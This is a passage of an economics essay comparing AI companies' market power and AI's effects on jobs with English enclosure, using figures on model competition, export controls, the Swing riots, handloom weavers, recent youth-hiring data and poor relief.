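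The other 20 percent includes the site, the only part of the AI industry that is land. Malik (2026), in *Abundance Has a Landlord*, argues that AI is making knowledge less valuable and "inflating the value of owning physical ground." That is plausible for places with a large electricity connection, since a new power line can take longer to build than a data center. But a data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so a site in Texas competes with one in Ohio. A landowner with a power connection can charge a lot only while connections are scarce everywhere the data center could go.

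### What a trained model earns

A company can keep a closed model on its own computers and sell access, which is at least as secure as a hedge around a field. But it can't stop another company from training a similar model, so it depends on the cost of training to keep competitors out.

High training costs favor a small number of sellers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run, and customers want a billion tasks. A single company breaks even at a price of $2 per task. Two companies that split the market evenly must each charge $3 to break even. If they compete until the price falls to $1, each loses its whole $1 billion, and one may leave the market. The survivor could then raise its price well above $2, at least until another company is willing to risk $1 billion.

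The leading companies are still spending heavily to compete. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Tully calculates an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent. The margin would be lower if it counted what the company pays its staff in shares. Nvidia's comparable margin is 67 percent with those costs included.

Anthropic's position has improved, though. It earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Its profits could become very large if that continued, but Mowshowitz reports that its adjusted margin was only 11 percent in the third quarter, even though revenue rose another 45 percent.

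A low margin doesn't rule out rent, because a company may earn a great deal from its current model and spend it all on developing the next one. If models go out of date quickly, it has little choice but to keep developing new ones. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some customers would presumably have stayed with an older Claude model if Anthropic hadn't offered a newer one. Still, a landowner who received a field in an enclosure award could rent it out for the rest of his life without replacing it.

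### Rivals and free substitutes

The best AI models are close in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best available model improved by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best was four or five months behind the best.

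Ranking models on a single scale can hide differences that matter to customers. Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and Google's did better with images. A company that buys AI mainly for programming may therefore have fewer good alternatives than the ranking implies.

More recent evidence suggests that competition in coding is also strong. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As a coding agent it scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at roughly half the cost per task. Unless Anthropic's model is better in ways the test doesn't measure, Anthropic will find it hard to keep charging twice as much.

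Downloadable models also limit prices. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees said that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize. The Record reported that the chairs' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs regard this adoption as a security risk, so they had no reason to understate how widely companies use these models. But Cursor's maker depends on good coding models and could easily afford closed ones.

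How well a free model can replace a paid one depends on the work. Someone summarizing a meeting may not notice that a model is six months behind. A company looking for flaws in its own software before attackers find them may want the best model available at almost any price. Rents are likely to be highest on the hardest work, and to disappear from each kind of work as free models become good enough for it.

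A company could try to escape this by keeping its best model for its own use, as English landowners sometimes farmed part of their estates instead of renting it out. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If the plan works, the return would come from reaching the next model sooner and would not show up in customers' bills.

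### Algorithms and compute

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that costs $600 million in computing to train today would cost $100 million next year and about $17 million the year after. Its owner is like a landowner whose neighbors could copy his best field for less every month.

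Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent gains in model ability came from better algorithms, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing went into training Claude. The cost of training is therefore a weaker barrier to competitors than it seemed. Many companies can use the same algorithm at once, and although a company can keep its algorithms secret, employees who leave take what they know with them.

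But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for the speed of progress in software:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 percent as fast. The exponents are rough assumptions, but any formula of this kind gives an advantage to companies that can run more experiments.

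Small rivals may also gain less from the same discovery. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A university that learned this method would benefit much less than a company with a huge data center.

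So the sixfold figure probably overstates how quickly a small newcomer could catch up. It matters more for the several large companies that already have the chips. The leading model companies seem to have an advantage over most of the world but little over each other, and most of them rent the compute that gives them this advantage.

An agreement among the leading companies could change this. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed that each company adopt "common limits" on its models and not go beyond a limit until it could monitor AI well enough. The limits are meant for safety, but they would also affect prices. If the developers of free, open-weight models ignored the limits, they would catch up and the leaders' rents would shrink. If the limits applied to everyone, the free models might stay behind for longer.

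### Customers who can't easily leave

A company can also earn rent from customers who would have to spend a lot to switch. Suppose a bank would have to spend $120,000 to move its software to a rival's AI and expects to use the new system for three years. Its current supplier can charge up to $40,000 a year more than the rival without losing the bank.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that this protects Anthropic better than the quality of its models does. It estimates that a model's lead on tests loses half its value in six to twelve months. But it puts the share of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54 percent of the market for coding AI in large companies, and says the tool is too deeply embedded in customers' systems for a better model to displace it.

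Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to the opposite risk, that Anthropic must pay for its computing while its customers can leave at any time. Both descriptions could be accurate, because customers may have the right to leave but be unable to afford switching. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 because its models had become less attractive by comparison. This is some evidence that customers were free enough to send new work elsewhere, although Anthropic's revenue still grew.

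Switching may become cheaper, since AI can increasingly rewrite software to work with a different supplier. Free models can also be hard to give up. The House chairmen warned that removing Chinese models from American companies would take years, though nobody charges rent for them.

Data gives its owner a similar advantage only when nobody else has anything like it, which rules out the public web pages that all AI companies train on. A hospital network's records or a decade of a factory's maintenance logs would be harder to replace. But such records usually belong to a company that uses AI, and it can let several AI companies bid for them.

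### When the government controls access

English law protected landowners by keeping other people off their land. In June 2026 the US government kept customers away from a company's products, an intervention no landlord would have wanted.

On June 2 the White House issued an executive order that let developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. Submission was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The models returned on July 1.

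Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted the use of a model, not just the transfer of technology. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

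Licensing can create rents by removing competitors. In the translator's case, the leading company could charge $50 instead of $20 if the government kept the rival's model off the market. But the company with the best model is the most likely to be refused permission, as Anthropic found. An enclosure award was permanent, while a licensed company's income depends on an official decision that can change within days.

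The same policy probably weakens American companies abroad. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reads the order as a warning to foreign customers not to build on American AI. A German manufacturer that lost access for 19 days has a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model ready, even if that model is worse.

The US government could raise AI owners' rents by restricting substitutes for their models. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whatever its merits for security, such a ban would work like the Corn Laws, because American contractors would have to buy from fewer sellers. The chairmen also want to encourage American open-weight models, which would limit the rise in prices if they were good.

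### Who gets the rest of the gain

A company that earns little or no rent can still sell something that makes other people rich. Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,000 to prepare a tax return and spends $600 of that on staff. With AI, it spends $300 on staff and $20 on the AI. The firm gains $280 per return, 14 times what it pays the AI company.

If the AI company had Anthropic's costs, about $10 of the $20 would go to computing suppliers and about $2 would be left as adjusted profit. Some of the $10 would then go to Nvidia, and some to the owners of power plants and land.

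The accounting firm may not keep its $280. If other firms buy the same AI and compete for clients, the price of a tax return could fall to $720 and the clients would get the whole gain. If the firm is the only one in town, or if clients rarely compare prices, its owners could keep most of the gain. The people who used to earn the $300 don't get the money in either case.

Under enclosure, when a landlord took more of a farm's income, it was usually clear who had gained. With AI, the staff could lose half their pay for this work while the AI company earned almost nothing, so low profits at AI companies are no evidence that workers are doing well. A tax on those profits would also miss most of the gain in this example.

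### How to recognize a landlord

Tracking the price of the same work over time would be a better test of whether AI owners can charge rent than measuring their revenue, since a company can sell a great deal at cost. Researchers could choose a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing 500 known software bugs, and record each month what the leading companies charge for them and what the computing costs. If prices stay well above costs long after several companies can do the work, the sellers have something like a landlord's position, but if prices fall within months, they are earning the temporary profits of an inventor.

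The shutdown in June 2026 could serve as an experiment. Records of AI use would show where the customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went during those 19 days, whether other companies raised prices or cut discounts, and how many customers came back in July. Anthropic's models had close substitutes if most customers moved to another model and did equally good work, but not if most stopped work and waited. However, 19 days is short enough that some customers may have waited to avoid the trouble of switching.

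Contract renewals would show how much AI suppliers earn from customers who can't easily leave. If a supplier can charge these customers more, it should raise prices more for existing customers, whose systems depend on its product, than for new customers buying the same product.

If Nvidia's margin falls toward those of ordinary manufacturers as chip supply grows over the next few years, its profits were a quasi-rent, however large. Rental prices for older chips would help show whether computing in general is still scarce or customers only want the latest model. For land, researchers could compare the prices of similar sites with and without a large power connection, then see whether the difference shrinks as utilities build more lines.

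## Whether AI displaces workers as enclosure did

A landowner who enclosed a village still needed people to work the land. A cottager who lost the use of the common became cheaper to hire, but he was as useful to a farmer or a mill owner as before. AI may make workers less useful to employers, and that could harm workers far more than enclosure did.

Cullen and colleagues' wage formula shows how AI could eliminate a job rather than just lower its wage. In the example of a worker and an employer who together produce 100, losing a common right cut the wage from 70 to 60, but the employer still wanted to hire. If the worker instead keeps an outside option of 40 and AI lets the employer produce 70 alone, they have 110 apart, more than the 100 they produce together, so the job disappears.

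A lost job may come back at a much lower wage. If other employers have the same AI, the worker's alternatives also get worse, and once those are worth only 10, the worker will take the job for 20. A fall in labor demand can therefore show up as low pay instead of unemployment.

Enclosure also reduced labor demand in some cases, most clearly where landlords turned cropland into sheep pasture. But during Parliamentary enclosure the number of farm workers grew and industry was expanding, so most people who lost land or a cow looked for work in an economy that still depended on human labor.

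### Tasks and the labor share

Economists often analyze automation by dividing production into tasks. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) applies this approach to the early Industrial Revolution. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. It also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and hire more people for the remaining tasks. Customers may also spend what they save on other things that take labor to make. Economists call this added demand for labor the productivity effect. New technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as driving a train.

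Cotton spinning is a good example of the productivity effect. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 it took 300. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, and the yarn still had to be woven, so the number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Many former spinners took up weaving, but women who had spun yarn in southern villages were too far away to benefit.

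What workers earn in total depends on their share of output, α, and on output itself:

workers' total earnings = α × output

If output is 100 and α is 0.6, workers earn 60. Suppose automation then cuts α to 0.3:

| Output after automation | Workers' earnings | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | −50% |
| 150 | 45 | −25% |
| 200 | 60 | None |
| 300 | 90 | +50% |

If labor's share of output, α, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, output has to double for workers' total income to stay level, whoever receives the other 70 percent. That takes 35 years if the economy grows 2 percent a year, and a little over 7 years at 10 percent. If new tasks for workers brought α back up to 0.4, output would have to rise only 50 percent.

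A fall in labor's share of income from 60 percent to 30 percent would be much larger than any in the Industrial Revolution. Allen estimates that labor's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent over several decades, and a 20 percent rise in output would have been enough to keep labor's total income from falling.

Baker and Conning's model of enclosure kept α constant. If it instead changes from α₀ to α₁, workers gain only if:

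output after ÷ output before > [1 − μ(1 − α₀)] / α₁

μ is again the share of the land's rent that workers were already paying, and it is 1 for a landless laborer. When α₀ and α₁ are equal, as in the enclosure model, he gains from any rise in output. When α falls from 0.6 to 0.3, he needs output to double, and a commoner who had used land for free would need it to more than triple. Most employees today are in the laborer's position, so enclosure itself would hardly affect them, but automation could.

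### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

If the main danger from AI is a fall in labor demand, machines may be a closer precedent than enclosure. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, was the main winter job on grain farms. Laborers did it by hand with a flail and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered threshing machine needed about a fifth as much labor, and a water-powered one about a tenth.

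In August 1830, laborers in Kent started to riot, and over the next two years the unrest spread to 45 counties. The Swing riots, named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers and a series of farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes where they found a machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

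The paper also gives winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. But its summary statistics put average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent, so these figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Either way, the machines raised winter unemployment and had no visible effect on summer unemployment, which fits their having replaced winter work.

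Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide some of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no more peaceful than other parishes before 1830.

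This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per machine, which can't be right. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines the researchers found would have caused more riots than took place. The simple comparison gives 0.35 to 0.39, which is probably too low because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. So the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that machines contributed to the riots is good.

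In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also markedly weaker where landowners had enclosed little land by 1820. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work on these smaller groups and the enclosure figures cover whole districts instead of single parishes. The results are what one would expect if losing winter work hurt a family most when it also had no common to fall back on and no mill nearby.

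### Handloom weavers

The handloom weavers wove cotton at home or in small workshops, and in the 1790s they lived well. In the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, their average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a loss of more than half after allowing for prices. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but only 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

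The timing doesn't fit the usual explanation, the power loom, very well. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when it had 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if each power loom did the work of three handlooms, power looms would have woven only about 15 percent of the cloth in 1820.

The number of weavers, meanwhile, had grown by 30 percent since 1806. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people without a better choice could take it up. As more of them did, merchants could pay less for each piece of cloth. The early part of the collapse therefore seems to have been caused at least as much by overcrowding as by automation. The machines mattered more by the mid-1820s, when a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

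Many weavers stayed in the trade because they had few other jobs to go to. Factory workers earned a quarter more than weavers by 1820, but the factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to take hundreds of thousands of weavers. Many also hated the idea of factory discipline, since at home they could choose when to work and could eat together as a family. Acemoglu and Johnson add in a footnote that returning to the land was presumably hard because enclosure had reduced the common. That is plausible for some families, but they offer no evidence for it, and a cow on the common had never been worth close to a weaver's wage.

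There were still 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s. Someone who only counted jobs would have thought the trade was healthy.

These events probably changed David Ricardo's mind about machines. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* to say that it could, and wrote in a letter that if machines did all the work that people do, "there would be no demand for labor."

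### Young workers since 2022

In American payroll data, hiring has fallen so far but pay hasn't, the reverse of what happened to the weavers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

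Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There was no similar gap among older workers, and overall employment at these companies rose about 6 percent.

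The companies were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them faster than before. The declines were also largest in occupations where people mostly ask the AI model Claude to do a task for them. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors don't claim that AI caused all this, and their checks give some reason for doubt. In a closely related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. The 8-point difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

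This could mean that adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for, since AI is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. It could also mean that the market for young graduates weakened for other reasons. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the two kinds of occupation had already diverged for a while during the pandemic. But the gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why only the young are affected.

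If AI is the cause of reduced hiring, it has so far hurt people trying to get jobs, while existing workers have kept theirs. Enclosure, by contrast, took grazing from families who were already using it.

The French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France post, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can easily do or assist. Among press reports, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) puts the fall at 28 percent for junior hires in office jobs, and *IA générative* (Le Monde Informatique) reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

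Those numbers may be less bad than they sound, because fewer people were leaving their jobs too. A firm of 100 people that loses 15 a year has to hire 15 to stay the same size. If only 10 leave, it can hire a third fewer people and still employ 100. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Fewer openings still make it harder for a 22-year-old to find a first job.

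A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, the news site Head Topics reported in November 2026. In the American data, by contrast, employment of young people in less exposed jobs grew.

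The evidence is therefore consistent with a real effect on entry-level office work in some countries, and it rules out mass displacement up to the middle of 2026. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that the net effect on jobs is still uncertain. Genre and Parpais describe a spring 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. On average, firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

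### Why finishing tasks isn't the same as taking jobs

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its visible effect on jobs. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent.

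This doesn't mean that 41 percent of freelancers are out of work. Someone has to find out which 41 percent of the projects came out well. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $150. If the attempt fails, the client pays the freelancer after all:

expected cost = $170 + (1 − success rate) × $1,000

In this example, trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 17 percent of the time. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying AI first costs $1,145 on average, so a sensible client wouldn't do it. At 41.3 percent, it costs $757.

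So a steady rise in ability could have almost no effect on work for some time and then a large one within a year. The American payroll data end in June 2026, five months before Anthropic reported the 41.3 percent figure. Companies also take time to reorganize around a new tool, so most of the hiring decisions in those data reflect what older, weaker models could do. The lack of mass displacement so far is therefore weak evidence about how models like this one will affect employment.

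The amount of work isn't fixed either, because clients will order more projects at $757 than at $1,000. The freelancer now does only 59 percent of them, so orders would have to rise by about 70 percent to keep the freelancer as busy as before, leaving aside any work checking the AI's attempts. Demand rose in a similar way when yarn became cheap. That is less likely with tax returns, because few people need more than one.

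Most jobs also include things that no freelance project does, such as working out what a client really wants or taking the blame when something goes wrong. An employee whose AI does 40 percent of her tasks may do more of the rest. But if a team of ten has 40 percent less to do and no extra customers, its manager could run it with six people. The gentlest way to shrink the team is to stop replacing people who leave, which would reduce hiring without adding dismissals.

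### A race that firms might regret

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their owners, because the workers they lay off are also customers.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by switching. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of $70. If people spend half of their income on the products of this group of firms, each layoff reduces the group's sales by $35. With ten firms of equal size, the firm that made the cut loses only $3.50 of those sales, and the other nine lose the rest.

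In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm that looks only at its own profit keeps automating until the cost of automating one more task reaches $66.50. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at $35. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them. A monopolist would automate the optimal amount because it bears the whole loss of sales.

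This resembles the race to enclose in Baker and Conning's model, except that the landowners in that model gained, while here everyone loses. Knowing about the problem doesn't help, because each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would correct the problem. A basic income would support the people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate.

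The demand side of the model is hard to accept. In the basic version, firms produce and sell exactly as much after the layoffs as before, at a lower price. The lower price enters the model as a loss to the firms but not as a gain to buyers. The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on these products. The paper reports that the problem remains even when they do, but a central bank or government could replace much of the missing spending. The argument is better as a warning about a fast transition than as a prediction about the long run.

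### If AI can do everything

Some economists think the long run is worse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages can keep rising forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. But if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work.

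Wages may rise until shortly before that point. Suppose every house needs some designing and some building, and machines learn to build for almost nothing. People order more houses, and designers earn more because their labor now limits how many houses can be built. Then machines learn to design for $2 an hour, and human designers can't charge more than that. Good wages during the transition therefore don't prove that workers will be all right at the end of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can also fall earlier, if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates the capital to make use of the workers they displace.

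Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that once AI and robots can fully replace labor, almost all income will go to whoever owns capital. Wages could still rise. If labor's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent while output grew a hundredfold, workers would earn two-thirds more. But they would receive a tiny share of total income, and they would have to compete with much richer people for anything that machines can't make more of. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce resources that can't be reproduced, such as land, could make a fall in wages worse.

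One serious argument that people will go on working for good pay is the historical record. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors note that in earlier waves of technology, people's general abilities kept them in work and real wages rose. New tasks that nobody had predicted have repeatedly appeared. But people got those tasks because the machines of the time couldn't do them, and a sufficiently general AI might learn a new task as fast as a person could.

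Another argument is that people may still have work even if AI is better at everything, because computing may be worth more in other uses. If an hour on a cluster of chips earns $500 in drug research, nobody will use it to answer a hotel's phone as long as a person will do that for $25. This holds only while chips are scarce. With enough chips, the least valuable hour of computing may be worth less than $25, and the hotel would then use AI to answer its phone. The argument shows that people will have work, as the handloom weavers did, but not how much it will pay.

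The argument I find hardest to dismiss is that people often want a person to do the work. Parents may prefer a human teacher for a four-year-old, and concert audiences may prefer a human pianist to even an excellent recording. If people chose to spend 30 percent of a much larger income on such work, α would stay at 0.3, and workers as a group would gain once output had more than doubled. Nobody knows how strong this preference will be after a generation has grown up with AI.

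### A new industrial north

Displaced villagers could, in principle, find work in the industrial north, although migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than other migrants to end up in manufacturing. A modern equivalent would have to be a fast-growing sector that needs many workers, does not require years of training, and is hard for AI to take over. Construction and care for the elderly are the usual suggestions.

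The payroll data show some sign of such a refuge. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in the exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. But these totals don't show whether a graduate who couldn't get a job as a programmer took one of the other jobs, or what it paid. Researchers could find out by following people who finished the same degree in 2018 and in 2024 and comparing their earnings five years after graduation.

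Living near a booming industry isn't enough to protect workers. Most handloom weavers already lived in the industrial north, and the industry booming there replaced them.

People who lost their work to spinning machines had turned to weaving. It paid well from about 1780 to 1800, but by 1820 it was one of the worst trades in the country. An accountant who retrains as an electrician at 40 needs the new trade to last 25 years, so the value of retraining depends heavily on how long robots take to catch up with software.

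## Compensation and political power, then and now

Villagers' compensation for losing a common depended on what Parliament recognized as property. Landowners decided whether to enclose, with votes weighted by the value of their land. Commissioners then compensated people for what they could prove they owned. A lord of the manor conventionally received a sixteenth of the land for his rights in the soil. Someone who rented a cottage with grazing rights often received nothing, because the compensation went to the cottage's owner.

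Suppose 40 households each graze a cow on a common. Ten own cottages that carry a legal right to graze, 12 rent such cottages, and 18 have no legal right but have always kept a cow there. The enclosure commissioners follow the law and give land to the ten owners and to the landlords of the 12 tenants. The other 30 households lose their grazing and get nothing.

Most commissioners seem to have followed the law. Heldring and colleagues report that historians now find little corruption, and quote one who thought the commissioners showed "almost an excessive regard for legality." Marx's word "robbery" therefore describes their conduct poorly. But their job was to divide land among people who already had property rights in it, so even scrupulous commissioners left out everyone else.

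Hammond and Hammond give examples of how unevenly the rules treated people. In 1769 the clergyman Henry Homer complained that cottagers had lost the furze and turf they used to cut, because the landowner claimed they had taken it only with his permission. Squatters who had built on the waste within the last twenty years were usually allowed, at best, to buy their own plots. Those who had been there longer often kept their plots but lost the use of the common. The pinder, who looked after stray animals, lost his post without compensation. Yet when reformers proposed replacing private enclosure Acts with a general law, they planned to compensate the parliamentary officials who would lose their fees.

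Small owners received land, but many couldn't afford to keep it. Turner estimates the cost at £12 an acre or more, which was almost five years' income on a twenty-acre farm. Even at £5 an acre, the highest figure the Hammonds give, the cost would have been about two years' income.

Fencing was especially hard on people with small plots. A square one-acre field needs about 280 yards of fence and a square 100-acre field about 2,800, so the small owner has to put up ten times as much fence per acre. At Louth in Lincolnshire, 67 people received an acre or less. The tithe owners took more than a third of the land, paid none of the costs, and had the other owners fence it. Ann Metcalf, whose plot was less than a tenth of an acre, had to help pay for fencing the tithe owners' 600 acres.

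In 1796 the promoter of a general enclosure bill wanted to exempt the poor from fencing costs, but a committee of MPs rejected this. Few of the people it would have helped could vote against those MPs. Under 10 percent of the population could vote, and about 85 percent of elections were uncontested. A wider franchise wouldn't have saved a particular common while consent to enclosure depended on landholding, but MPs who needed cottagers' votes would have had a reason to accept the exemption.

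### Poor relief and the Speenhamland scale

Under a law of 1601, each parish taxed its property owners to support people who couldn't support themselves. For most of the 17th century, these were mainly old people, widows and orphans. In the second half of the 18th century, parishes in the south and east began to support many more men who were fit to work. The economist George Boyer reports that relief spending rose from 1 percent of GDP around 1750 to 2.7 percent around 1820.

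The best-known form of this relief is the scale that Berkshire magistrates adopted at Speenhamland in May 1795, when bread was very expensive. It guaranteed each family a weekly income that depended on the family's size and the price of bread. When a gallon loaf cost a shilling, the guarantee for a couple with two children was 7s. 6d. If the family earned 6s., the parish paid the other 1s. 6d. If the loaf rose to 1s. 4d., the guarantee rose to 9s. 6d. Parishes typically used such scales only in years of high food prices.

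Boyer (2009), in *An Economic Model of the English Poor Law*, a chapter first published in 1990, concludes that parishes adopted this kind of relief because laborers had lost land and cottage industry was declining. The evidence is stronger for the decline of cottage industry than for the loss of land. Boyer later accepted research by Shaw-Taylor and by Clark and Clark, who found that few laborers had common rights to lose. Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, compared parishes and linked relief spending to the crops they grew, the political power of farmers, distance from London, and the availability of cottage work. So relief probably made up for lost spinning income more than for lost grazing.

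Relief also helped the farmers who ran the parish. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, but they had to make sure that laborers didn't leave for good. Suppose it takes £20 a year to keep a laborer in the village, and the farmers who hire laborers pay half of the parish's poor tax:

| | Employed all year | Laid off in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | £20 | £14 |
| Poor relief | £0 | £6 |
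| Total cost to farmers | £20 | £17 |
| Cost to other taxpayers | £0 | £3 |

The laborer receives £20 whether or not the farmer lays him off, but if he is laid off, family farmers and shopkeepers pay £3 of it. Boyer explains in *Politics and Welfare* that farmers could arrange this because large property holders had up to six votes each in parish elections. Farmers in livestock districts needed about the same amount of labor all year, so they had less to gain from layoffs, and fewer able-bodied men there received relief.

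Relief kept many families fed when wages alone would not have, but it gave them little independence because the farmers who employed them also controlled the payments. In 1834 Parliament reformed the system to push able-bodied people who wanted help into workhouses, and real relief spending per person fell 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. Parliament had required compensation for the common rights it recognized, but nobody compensated laborers for the loss of relief.

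### Allotments and the commons that survived

Some landowners rented laborers small plots to grow food. The movement gained strength after the Swing riots of 1830. Tankard's *‘A garden to every cottage’* describes its aim as making laborers less dependent on wages and poor relief, but landowners didn't want them to become too independent. In Sussex, people thought an eighth of an acre was the most a man could dig without becoming too tired to work for his employer.

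Whether a laborer could get an allotment depended largely on where he lived. In 1873 Wiltshire had 15,445 allotments and Sussex had 2,782. Around 240 of Sussex's 270 or so rural parishes seem to have had none between 1830 and 1845. The plots could also disappear. The Duke of Richmond set aside 11 acres for allotments at Tangmere in 1832, but they were gone by 1867, when his son owned the estate.

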